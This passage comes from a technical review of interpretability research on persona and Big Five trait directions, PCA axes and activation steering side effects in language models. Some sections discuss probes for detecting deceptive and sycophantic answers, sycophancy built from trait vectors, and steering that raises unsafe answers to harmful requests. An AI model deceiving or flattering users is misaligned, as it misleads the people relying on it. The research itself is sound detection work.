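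Some traits and roles suggest that PC1 differs from the competence axis. Knowledge and vocabulary are part of the competence axis, but in Qwen 3 and Llama, "erudite" and "specialized" are among the strongest traits on PC3, not PC1. "Calm" and "mercurial" differ in temperament rather than intellect. The roles furthest from the assistant include prophets, bards and hermits, who are strange but not unintelligent.

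The two studies may also have found the same plane with differently placed axes. Suppose a model has a competence direction c and a warmth direction w, both of length 1 and at right angles. One list of traits might lead PCA to choose c and w themselves. Another might lead it to choose

p = (c + w)/√2 and q = (w − c)/√2

Here p runs from competent and warm to incompetent and cold, and q from warm but unintellectual to intellectual but cold. Llama's trait components look somewhat like p and q. Its PC1 contrasts "strategic" and "supportive" with "impulsive" and "petty", and its PC3 contrasts "empathetic" and "forgiving" with "technical" and "erudite". The cosine between p and c is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so comparing single axes would give only a moderate match even though the planes are identical.

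To test directly how the Assistant Axis relates to the competence and warmth components, researchers could extract the axis and the 385 trait vectors from the same layer of one model, then compute the axis's cosine with each component. Because the components are at right angles, the sum of the two squared cosines is the share of the axis's squared length that lies in their plane. A cosine near 1 with competence would mean that the axis and competence are nearly the same direction. Cosines of 0.7 with both would place the axis almost entirely in the plane, midway between the two components. Low cosines with both would mean that assistant-likeness is mostly distinct from competence and warmth.

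Even a cosine near 1 would not show whether "competence" or "assistant-likeness" is the better name for the direction. Testing that would require characters who have one quality without the other, such as a learned but theatrical poet and a courteous clerk who knows very little. The poet should be closer to the assistant's end if the direction represents competence, and the clerk should be closer if it represents assistant-likeness.

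### Smaller sets of personas

Smaller studies also find that persona vectors overlap. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) extracted eight vectors for styles of reasoning, such as "planner", "explorer" and "verifier", in each of four models. The effective rank of each set, measured by the participation ratio, ranged from 1.85 in a small Llama-based model to 3.74 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, out of a possible 8.

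Such low ranks do not require the vectors to be near-copies of each other. For eight vectors of length 1 with the same cosine c between every pair, the participation ratio without centring is

PR = 8 / (1 + 7c²)

In the Llama-based model, the average absolute cosine between the vectors was 0.55. If every pair of vectors had that cosine, the ratio would fall to 2.6. Uneven cosines reduce it further, and differences in the vectors' lengths can too. Some of the overlap makes sense, since solving a problem and verifying the solution involve similar work. Some may come from the prompts, because each pair of prompts told the model either to adopt a style of reasoning or to avoid one. The vectors could therefore share a component for reasoning openly in the answer, whatever the style.

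Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether the vectors help predict if a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly. They measured how strongly each persona direction was active during the model's reasoning and trained a classifier on these measurements. The persona directions did not clearly outperform random ones, so a set of persona vectors can occupy a compact space without being especially informative about a model's performance.

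Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had more success with a different task, detecting deception and sycophancy. In Llama 3.2-3B, they extracted vectors for eight deceptive personas (including a "spin doctor"), seven honest ones (including a "fact checker") and the default assistant. PC1 separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, which is unsurprising because the personas were chosen to differ in this way. More informatively, the assistant was close to the honest group. A businesslike manner alone does not explain this, because many of the deceptive personas were also professionals, such as brokers and handlers. A similar analysis also clearly separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic personas.

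The researchers then trained probes to classify answers from ten datasets, five for each behaviour. One set of probes used the full activations, and the other used only an answer's coordinates on the first three persona components. The three-coordinate probes usually transferred better to datasets they had not been trained on, although some did worse on new examples from their own dataset. This may be because full activations contain many details specific to one dataset, such as its topics or prompt format, and a probe with only three coordinates can use fewer of them.

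The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes on full activations transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The term "sycophancy" may therefore cover more than one direction. Mahadik and Skapars found similar results in Llama 3-8B, but they have not tested other model families.

### What exists before post-training

If the arrangement of traits comes from pretraining, it reflects how people write about each other, whereas an arrangement that comes from post-training may reflect what developers want from an assistant. Anthropic reports in its summary of the Assistant Axis work that the axis looks very similar in base and post-trained models.

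Much of the support for this comes from a test on Gemma 2 27B. Lu and colleagues took the role-play answers that the instruction-tuned model had written, ran them through the base model, and repeated the PCA. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned model. In both models, "bohemian" and "bard" were at one end of PC1 and "engineer" was at the other.

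The test is limited because the base model did not write the text. An instruction-tuned model writes very differently when playing a bard than when playing an engineer, and the base model's activations will reflect those differences when it reads the answers. The instruction-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so the two should process the same text similarly unless post-training changed a lot. The test is good evidence that post-training did not reorganise how Gemma reads these characters, but it does not show that the base model would produce the same axes if it wrote the characters itself.

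Lu and colleagues also report a cosine above 0.99 between the two versions' vectors for every role, but this may mean little. Role vectors are averages, so they can share a large constant offset. If the offset has length 10 and each role adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything else, the vectors for two unrelated roles have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. The cosines between components are more informative because the researchers subtracted the mean first.

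Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided the problem by using text that the base model wrote. They studied the open model OLMo-3-7B at 17 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in pretraining. A base model does not reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex as, for example, harmful or harmless, and had the model continue the description in a given situation. They then computed contrastive vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

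Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but how well they steered the model varied across the four traits. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect early, while the one for humour still had little effect at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet vectors from early in pretraining could steer the post-trained model. The main results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

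These results are strong evidence that some trait directions exist before post-training, but four traits are too few to show how traits in general are arranged. The vectors for evil and impolite changed in parallel during pretraining, so the two may be related. To test the whole arrangement, researchers could extract a few hundred trait vectors from a base model's own text and compare the trait-relation matrix with that of the post-trained version. The adjective results from base Llama models already suggest that the arrangement originates in pretraining.

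The Assistant Axis also seems to build on something models learn before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", it produced more words like "friendly" and "helpful". The direction therefore already had a related meaning before post-training, but the experiment does not show that it was also the main axis along which characters differed at that stage.

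Post-training evidently adds to this. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing their own text. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that the Assistant Axis began as a direction for helpful, harmless people and only later became associated with being an AI.

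## Do the Big Five have separate directions?

The maps described so far started from hundreds of traits or roles and ended with a few broad axes. The Big Five fall between these two levels. They are broad but supposedly distinct, so a model might have a separate direction for each. Two studies looked for these directions. In one, the five overlap substantially, and in the other they are almost at right angles.

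### Two conflicting results

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, calculated a difference of means for each trait. They used BIG5-CHAT, a public dataset of texts labelled as high or low in one of the five traits. They used the activation at the last token of each text and standardised every coordinate first. They then combined the vectors from different layers into one vector per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated high texts from low ones well. These are the cosines between the five vectors:

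| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

The table omits the model's name, but the study mainly used Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space rarely have a cosine outside ±0.05, so only the 0.04 between conscientiousness and extraversion is small enough that it could be due to chance.

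Reversing neuroticism to make it emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of 0.39. The desirable ends of the five traits therefore point partly the same way, as they would if every vector had a shared component for general approval. The vectors are still far from identical. Their participation ratio, calculated from the cosines in the table without centring, is 2.9, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 5 (all orthogonal).

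Bhandari and colleagues also report that three principal components account for 93% to 96% of the variance among the five vectors in each of four models. This is weaker evidence of overlap than it sounds, because if they centred the vectors first, as is standard, three components would account for 75% of the variance even for vectors at right angles. The first component's share is more informative, at 50% to 56% compared with 25% for vectors at right angles.

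When the researchers forced all five directions to be at right angles to each other, steering became much weaker. They therefore separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. In the table, extraversion and openness meet this condition, as do agreeableness and neuroticism if the rule ignores the cosine's sign. They argue that the weaker overlaps reflect meaning the traits share, and that a model needs this shared meaning to respond coherently.

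But in a follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), some of the same researchers used a symmetric method to set the five directions at right angles and found that steering kept its strength. In Llama 3 8B, the gap in trait scores between positive and negative steering averaged 3.1 points on a five-point scale both before and after. The two results may differ because the researchers separated the vectors differently. Openness and extraversion, with a cosine of 0.68, are 47 degrees apart. One way to widen the angle to 90 degrees is to leave openness alone and turn extraversion by 43 degrees, which leaves extraversion with a cosine of only 0.73 with its original direction. The symmetric method turns each vector by about 21 degrees, so both keep a cosine of 0.93 with their original directions.

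The symmetric method seemed to make the text less fluent. The fluency score for steering towards extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5. However, the fluency prompt printed in the 2025 study contains instructions to rate the personality trait instead of fluency. If the judge received this prompt as printed and the follow-up reused it, the scores do not measure fluency.

Frising and Balcells found much less overlap between traits with their regression probes for Llama 3.3 70B. At layer 18 of 80, the inner products between probes for different traits were small, while probes for the same trait aligned reasonably well whether the activations came from the prompt, its last token or the model's answer. They report that other layers looked the same. The directions of greatest variance changed almost completely from one token position to another, but at a given position they tended to align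 across traits. Frising and Balcells concluded that these directions carry no information about the traits.

### Why the two methods disagree

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Bhandari and colleagues | Frising and Balcells |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Texts | Texts labelled high or low in one trait | Ten questions answered in the manner of 406 characters |
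| Trait measure | Two categories | Scores from a 50-item questionnaire |
| Layers | Weighted combination of many | Each layer separately, with layer 18 shown |
| Direction | Difference of means | Linear regression |

Any of these could affect the overlap, but the last is enough on its own, as the earlier example of kindness and generosity showed. How much the two methods disagree also depends on the variance of the activations. Let c be the list of covariances between each activation coordinate and the trait score, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If the activations and scores are roughly normally distributed, the two directions are

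difference of means: d ∝ c

regression: w = Σ⁻¹c

The symbol ∝ means "points the same way as". Regression in effect divides by the variance of the activations, which shrinks the probe's component along the directions where activations vary most. If several traits share such a direction, a regression probe mostly discards it, while a difference of means keeps it.

Suppose that activations had three coordinates, uncorrelated across characters: liveliness, with a variance of 4, and sociability and curiosity, with a variance of 1 each. Let the trait scores be

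extraversion = ½ liveliness + sociability

openness = ½ liveliness + curiosity

The two traits then correlate at 0.5. The covariances with the three coordinates are (2, 1, 0) for extraversion and (2, 0, 1) for openness, so the difference-of-means vectors have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. The regression weights are (½, 1, 0) and (½, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to personality. If the liveliness coordinate also reflected the topic of the question, its variance might be 16 while its covariance with each trait stayed at 2. The difference-of-means vectors would not change, but the regression weights would become (⅛, 1, 0) and (⅛, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.02. Each would have a cosine of 0.12 with the liveliness axis, which is the direction of greatest variance. Frising and Balcells reported both patterns, and here they arise even though the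 two traits share a good deal. Standardising each coordinate, as Bhandari and colleagues did, would not usually have the same effect, because a shared component is likely to be spread over many coordinates.

Noise could also lower the overlap, because the regression probes have far more weights than data points. Probes for the same trait align across token positions, which suggests that they are not mostly noise but doesn't show how much noise they contain.

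Trait directions computed as a difference of means can share a large component. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with 24 copies of it, each trained to have one trait, and took the shift in average activation as the direction for that trait. All 276 cosines between these directions were positive, even for traits that produce opposite behaviour. A component common to all the trained models made up about half the length of each direction.

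Applying logistic regression and difference of means to the same activations would show how much the method matters. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression classifiers on BIG5-CHAT texts in Llama 3 8B to predict whether a text is high or low in a trait. One could compare these classifiers' weights with the difference-of-means vectors for the same texts and model. Hoppe and colleagues found that steering with several independently trained classifiers made the text incoherent. They attribute this to earlier interventions changing the activations that later ones act on, which could happen even with directions at right angles, so the incoherence is not direct evidence that the classifiers overlap.

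Neither method gives a single correct direction for a trait. A regression probe is better for detecting a trait because it filters out what other traits would also produce, while a difference of means is better for describing how high and low texts differ and may also be better for steering. In tests on small Llama models in *The Steerable Self*, adding difference-of-means vectors raised trait scores by about 25% at the best layer, while steering with probes was unreliable.

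Similarly, steering with Frising and Balcells's probes could change which statements about extraversion the model chose from a list, but had little visible effect on open-ended answers. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect even on choices from the list. In the example above, pushing along (⅛, 1, 0) would add sociability with almost none of the liveliness that usually accompanies it. That combination may be rare in the model's training text, which could explain why the probes steer poorly, though neither study tested this.

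### Neurons that respond to one trait

Researchers have also looked for separate traits in single neurons. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked it which trait each one measures. For every neuron in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes one token at a time, they ranked the statements by how strongly the neuron responded. They counted a neuron as selective for extraversion, for example, if the extraversion statements ranked near the top.

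Harada and Hamada took the top 10% of neurons for each trait and measured how much these sets overlapped. For every pair of traits, the overlap was far below what random selection would produce. However, the selection method makes overlap unlikely, because a neuron that ranks one trait's statements at the top must rank the other traits' statements lower. They scored each neuron's ranking by average precision, which equals 1 when all the statements for a trait come first. If a neuron ranks the 12 extraversion statements first, its score for openness cannot exceed 0.33. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not look for neurons that respond to combinations of traits.

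A selective neuron also differs from a trait direction. The questionnaire includes reversed statements, so "tends to be quiet" is an extraversion statement, just as "is talkative" is. A neuron that responds to both detects that a statement is about extraversion, whereas a trait direction separates extraverts from introverts. A model could have entirely separate neurons for statements about each of the five traits, and its trait directions could still overlap.

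This difference may explain why the neuron overlaps do not follow the pattern in human data. Psychologists sometimes group the Big Five into two broader traits, stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). Harada and Hamada found relatively low overlap between agreeableness and conscientiousness, although both belong to stability. The cosines from BIG5-CHAT fit this grouping somewhat better. With neuroticism reversed, they average 0.50 for pairs within a group and 0.32 for pairs across groups.

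Another study of Llama 3 8B, *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025), found a lot of overlap between the traits. For each trait, the researchers searched the last layer for the set of coordinates that best distinguished statements expressing the trait from statements that did not. Of the 4,096 coordinates, 312 were in the sets for all five traits. The three sets with published sizes each contained about 1,200 coordinates. If all five sets were that large and independent, only about 8 coordinates would be in all of them. Each set also had between 62 and 209 coordinates that were in no other set.

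This overlap is large compared with chance, though Cintas and colleagues interpret it as modest because ethical views shared more coordinates (719). It is also consistent with the overlapping differences of means. Both methods compare statements expressing high and low levels of one trait at a time, so both pick up anything the five comparisons share, such as a positive or negative tone.

Harada and Hamada also tested whether changing the neurons changes the model's classifications. They raised the neurons for a target trait to near the top of their normal range and lowered those for the correct trait to near the bottom. They did this to 30% of the neurons in layer 16, then used a linear classifier on the activations to see which trait it detected. For some traits, the classifier switched to the target more than 80% of the time.

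The effect on the model's own answers was smaller, even though the researchers changed 30% of the neurons across the whole model. The label switched to the target trait in at most about half the cases. Extraversion was the easiest label to produce, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" (this questionnaire's name for neuroticism) often led to "extraversion" instead. Conscientiousness and openness showed smaller effects. When the researchers changed only layer 16, the labels hardly ever switched to the target.

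The neurons therefore influence how the model classifies statements, but a linear classifier overestimates their influence. The experiment also provides little evidence about personality in the model's writing, because the model only output the name of a trait. It could mislabel a statement about tidiness as extraversion without becoming more extraverted.

### Is personality separate from reasoning?

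Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, makes the stronger claim that personality traits lie at right angles to one another and occupy a different part of activation space from reasoning. If so, a developer could change a model's personality without making it less intelligent. Wang trained a small network on top of Qwen2.5-0.5B to predict fictional characters' Big Five scores from samples of their text. Another language model supplied the scores.

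The right angles between traits are not a discovery about Qwen, because the training procedure imposed them. The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, includes the term

L = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The columns of W are the five trait directions, and I is the identity matrix. This term is zero only when the directions have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Wang included it so that each trait could be adjusted without affecting the others. Training also changed the last four of the model's 24 layers, so the directions do not simply describe the original model.

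In Wang's t-SNE plot, characters with similar openness scores lie near one another. This shows that the trained network groups characters by openness, which is what Wang trained it to do. Wang presents the plot as confirmation that the traits are geometrically separate, but t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two by keeping close neighbours together. It does not preserve angles, so the plot can't show the angles between trait directions.

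The evidence on reasoning is weaker still, because the study does not define a reasoning direction or report scores on a reasoning benchmark. Its steering experiment measured how villainous the text became and whether it remained coherent. A low cosine between a personality vector and a reasoning vector would not show that personality and reasoning are separate. The model's activations have 896 coordinates, so even two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

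Bhandari and colleagues (2025) steered models up and down on each trait and tested them on MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, which tests reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, MMLU scores changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, while ARC scores fell by as much as 6 points and rose by as much as 2. In Ministral 8B, with stronger steering, raising neuroticism lowered the ARC score from 83% to 74%. A drop that large on 500 questions is unlikely to be sampling error. Personality steering can thus leave most of a model's ability intact, but personality and ability are not fully separate in these models.

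### Building sycophancy from traits

If a model did have a direction for each broad trait, researchers might be able to describe more specific behaviour as a combination of them. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. They suggest, for example, that it might be roughly agreeableness minus conscientiousness:

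v(sycophancy) ≈ v(agreeableness) − v(conscientiousness)

The researchers first calculated difference-of-means vectors for sycophancy and the six HEXACO traits, using 200 pairs of contrasting texts for each. They tested four small Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Sycophancy aligned most strongly with extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. This does not support the formula above, which requires a negative relationship with conscientiousness unless the two trait vectors overlap.

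The sycophancy vector was also notably similar to the honesty-humility vector. This is odd because it is people low in honesty-humility who flatter others to get what they want. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one part of the trait, makes sycophancy stronger. The contrasting texts used for different traits could also share a style. For instance, sycophantic and extraverted replies are both likely to be enthusiastic, and a difference of means would keep that enthusiasm in both vectors. The researchers plan to make their texts more varied to reduce such mixing.

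Cosines alone cannot show which traits contribute to a behaviour when the trait vectors overlap. Suppose extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.68, as in the table above, and sycophancy has a cosine of 0.6 with extraversion. Even if sycophancy had no further connection with openness, their cosine would be 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.41. Finding each trait's separate contribution requires fitting the sycophancy vector as a weighted sum of all the trait vectors. Jain and colleagues planned to build such sums and test whether adding or removing them changes how sycophantic a model is, but their results so far show only that some of the vectors are similar.

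### How deep in the model traits appear

Studies also differ on where in the model they find personality information. Harada and Hamada found it in the early layers. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of the five traits a questionnaire statement measures, and tested it on one held-out statement at a time. In all the models, accuracy rose sharply and levelled off about a fifth of the way through the layers, around layer 6 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Smaller models from the same families had very similar curves. In contrast, Cintas and colleagues found large differences only in the final third of the layers when they compared statements that match a trait with statements that do not.

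Harada and Hamada suggest that models recognise a trait in early layers but depend on later layers to express it in a reply. That may be true, but it doesn't explain this disagreement, because Cintas and colleagues also recorded activations while the model read finished statements. The tasks still differed, as one was to tell the five traits apart and the other was to tell statements high in a single trait from statements low in it.

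The choice of measure probably matters more. Cintas and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the two groups. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, it grew from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31. Much of this growth could reflect larger activations, since every layer adds to the residual stream. Multiplying all the activations by ten would make the distance ten times larger without making the groups easier to tell apart.

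The silhouette score avoids this problem. It compares a, a point's average distance from its own group, with b, its average distance from the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves s unchanged. For the five traits, the average score rose from between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1 to about 0.8 at layer 31. Separation therefore improved with depth, but far less than the raw distances suggest. Cintas and colleagues also tried to detect matching statements using the most informative coordinates they could find in a layer. For agreeableness, this caught only 25% of the matching statements at layer 1, compared with nearly all at layer 31. By this measure, the information was hard to use at layer 1, which is compatible with a classifier reading it well by layer 6.

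"Where" can therefore refer to at least four different things:

| Measure | What it locates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | Where the information becomes readable | Levels off about a fifth of the way through |
| Number of selective neurons | Where single neurons respond to one trait's statements | Layers 6–11 and 16–19 of 32 in Llama 3 8B |
| Distance between groups | Where the difference in activations is largest | Final third of the layers |
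| Effect of steering | Where adding a vector changes the output | Varies between studies |

Steering results vary even within a single study. Wang reports that personality representations emerge in layers 18 to 24 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but that steering worked best at layers 14 to 16. Bhandari and colleagues found that the best layer depended on the trait and the prompt, while Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference between layers. A trait can be easy to read at a layer where it is hard to change. Harada and Hamada's classifier was most accurate at layer 16, but changing the neurons alone at that layer almost never produced the intended label.

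## What changes when one trait is pushed

Two trait directions may be similar only because the texts used to find them share some feature, such as long sentences, that doesn't affect how kindly or generously the model writes. To test this, researchers steer the model towards one trait and measure the changes in its other traits, called off-target effects. They then compare these with the changes predicted from the cosine similarities between the directions.

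### The linear prediction

Let u and v be the unit directions for kindness and generosity at one layer, and let the reading on a trait be the dot product of the activation h with that trait's direction. Steering towards kindness with strength α changes the reading on generosity to

v·(h + αu) = v·h + α(u·v) = v·h + α cos(u, v)

Pushing kindness with strength α raises the kindness reading by α, because u·u = 1. If α is 4 and the cosine between the kindness and generosity directions is 0.6, the kindness reading rises by 4 and the generosity reading by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The prediction is symmetric, so pushing generosity with strength 4 would also raise the kindness reading by 2.4.

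At the layer where the researcher adds the vector, the cosine prediction always holds, because it is simple arithmetic. The text may still not change as predicted, because later layers process the activation first. For a small push, a trait's score in the text changes by about α(g·u), where g is the gradient, the direction along which that score rises fastest. The cosine prediction assumes that g points the same way as v. The two may differ, because v describes how generous text differs from ungenerous text, while g describes what makes the model write generously. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but do not respond to difference-of-means steering, because the direction that separates the examples does not line up with the step that produces word probabilities.

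The limits of the scale also affect larger pushes. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, a push that raises one trait from 50 to 73 out of 100 would raise another from 93.5 to only 97.5. Some responses change in steps. When Frising and Balcells had a steered model choose statements from a list, its choices changed only at certain strengths, so a weak effect on another trait could go unnoticed. Very strong steering makes the text incoherent, and several trait scores can then fall at once, regardless of the cosines.

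### Steering "nervous" and measuring "careless"

*PERSONA* used the contrastive method to extract ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five trait. They include outgoing and solitary, dependable and careless, and nervous and calm. The paper describes the directions as nearly at right angles to each other, except for opposite ends of the same trait.

The reported cosines do not fit that description. Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, outgoing and careless 0.64, nervous and careless 0.60, and calm and careless −0.71. A shared good–bad component could explain all of these values except the one for outgoing and careless. The researchers attribute the similarities to associations and stereotypes in the training text.

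They then steered the model towards "nervous" and had a judge score both nervousness and carelessness.

| Strength of "nervous" | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

As steering strength increased from 0 to 2, the nervous score rose by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4, or 18% as much. The researchers conclude that steering stays well targeted even when directions overlap. However, the careless score started near zero, where a push changes the score less. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) with p as the score divided by 100, stretch the ends of the scale. In log-odds, carelessness rose 38% as much as nervousness.

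Both figures are below the 60% that the cosine predicts. If the "nervous" and "careless" vectors are equally long, pushing "nervous" at strength 2 moves the activation as far along the careless direction as pushing "careless" at strength 1.2. But "nervous" at strength 2 produced a careless score of only 18.2, while "careless" produced 83.8 at strength 1. The component that the two directions share therefore seems to do little to make the text careless.

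The two vectors also had opposite effects on safety. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. This rose to 29.1% with the "careless" vector and fell to 21.1% with the "nervous" one. The changes are small. They are compatible with the vectors' cosine of 0.60, because a behaviour can increase along one direction and decrease along another 53 degrees away.

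To support the claim that traits are independent, the researchers held "outgoing" at strength 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness changed by about 5.3 points per unit of strength. Per unit, the off-target effect was about 11% of the on-target one, not far below the 18% for "nervous" and "careless". Agreeableness also started at about 90 out of 100, so it had little room to rise.

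Another test checked whether off-target effects add up. "Inventive" alone raised the careless score by 0.7 points, and "nervous" alone raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. The test was easy to pass because "inventive" contributed almost nothing.

### Predicting side effects for 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested the cosine prediction on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they steered at five strengths along each of about 50 directions that reliably changed their target behaviour. A judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. Each entry M_ij in the resulting table of effects is the slope of the score for behaviour j against the strength of direction i.

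Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant off-target effect. The median of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in off-target effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

No symmetric measure could have predicted all the effects, because the sign of some effects depended on which trait in a pair was steered. Among pairs in which steering each trait significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

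Under the gradient formula, pushing one trait can raise a second even when pushing the second lowers the first. Suppose the directions for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6, and the gradients of their scores are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Pushing thoroughness by 1 then raises disclosure by 0.5, while pushing disclosure by 1 lowers thoroughness by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2).

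Ong and colleagues improved the prediction by taking the later layers into account. From unsteered text, they learned a matrix W that predicts an activation four or five layers further on, and a probe r_j that detects behaviour j there. The predicted effect of direction u_i is then

M_ij ∝ (Wu_i)·r_j

For the top tenth of predicted effects, this formula gave the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its rank correlations with the measured effects were modest, at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

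A single axis from elaborate to terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects of steering. When the researchers scored unsteered answers on the same behaviours, the main axis explained only 9% to 10%, so the pattern came from steering and not from the list of behaviours or the judge. Most of the 67 behaviours are ways of answering rather than personality traits, so the figures may differ for traits such as warmth and cruelty.

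*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result in a 35-billion-parameter model. Vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, all mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. Prompts and training also have side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, which used these methods instead of steering, a typical off-target effect was about a quarter of the on-target one.

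### Steering several traits at once

The linear prediction is that adding two unit directions with a cosine of c, each at strength α, moves each reading by α(1 + c). The two traits should therefore strengthen each other when the cosine is positive and weaken each other when it is negative. In a related theorem, Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can express both traits if the cosine is zero or positive and the second vector is strong enough, but that no strength of the second vector achieves this if the cosine is negative.

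Steering with several vectors is less predictable in practice. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes conflicting findings on whether trait vectors can simply be added, and extracts a direction for each combination of traits directly. Hoppe and colleagues found that steering with several independently trained classifiers made the text incoherent, so they trained the classifiers in sequence. They trained the first on ordinary activations, and each later one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered along the earlier classifiers' directions at random strengths.

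This procedure tends to make a new direction ignore the earlier ones. In a simplified version with least squares, let the activations have variance 1 in every direction, and let the earlier steering add a random amount with variance σ² along a unit direction u. If c is now the list of covariances between the activations and the new trait, the new direction is

w = (I + σ²uuᵀ)⁻¹c = c − [σ²/(1 + σ²)](u·c)u

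The component of c along u shrinks by a factor of 1 + σ². For example, if u = (1, 0), c = (0.6, 0.8) and σ² = 4, the new direction is (0.12, 0.8), and the cosine with u falls from 0.6 to 0.15. In the actual method, the vectors can act at different layers, so the later classifier learns to ignore the earlier push as it appears at the later layer.

Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and a large increase suggests a loss of coherence.

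| Condition | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Independent training | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Sequential training | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

Sequential training moved all three traits much further than independent training did, with about half the perplexity. But the traits hardly moved when the layers were chosen at random, so the choice of layer was just as important.

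The sequentially trained directions were also closer to right angles with each other, but this may not be why they worked better. Another reason could be that they were trained on the kind of shifted activations they would later act on. In one earlier study, forcing finished Big Five vectors to right angles weakened steering. Models answered this test with one-sentence self-descriptions of fewer than 15 words, so a model could score as extraverted without behaving that way in a longer conversation.

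### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

The effect of steering also depends on how strongly the model already shows a trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Of these, 19 are general traits (including the Big Five), 17 are for therapists, 8 are for primary-school teachers and 9 are for AI agents that carry out tasks.

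A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. Let B be the score without steering and Δ the gain at the highest strength, 2.5, both averaged over several layers. Zeng and colleagues define three categories:

- **Natural:** B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
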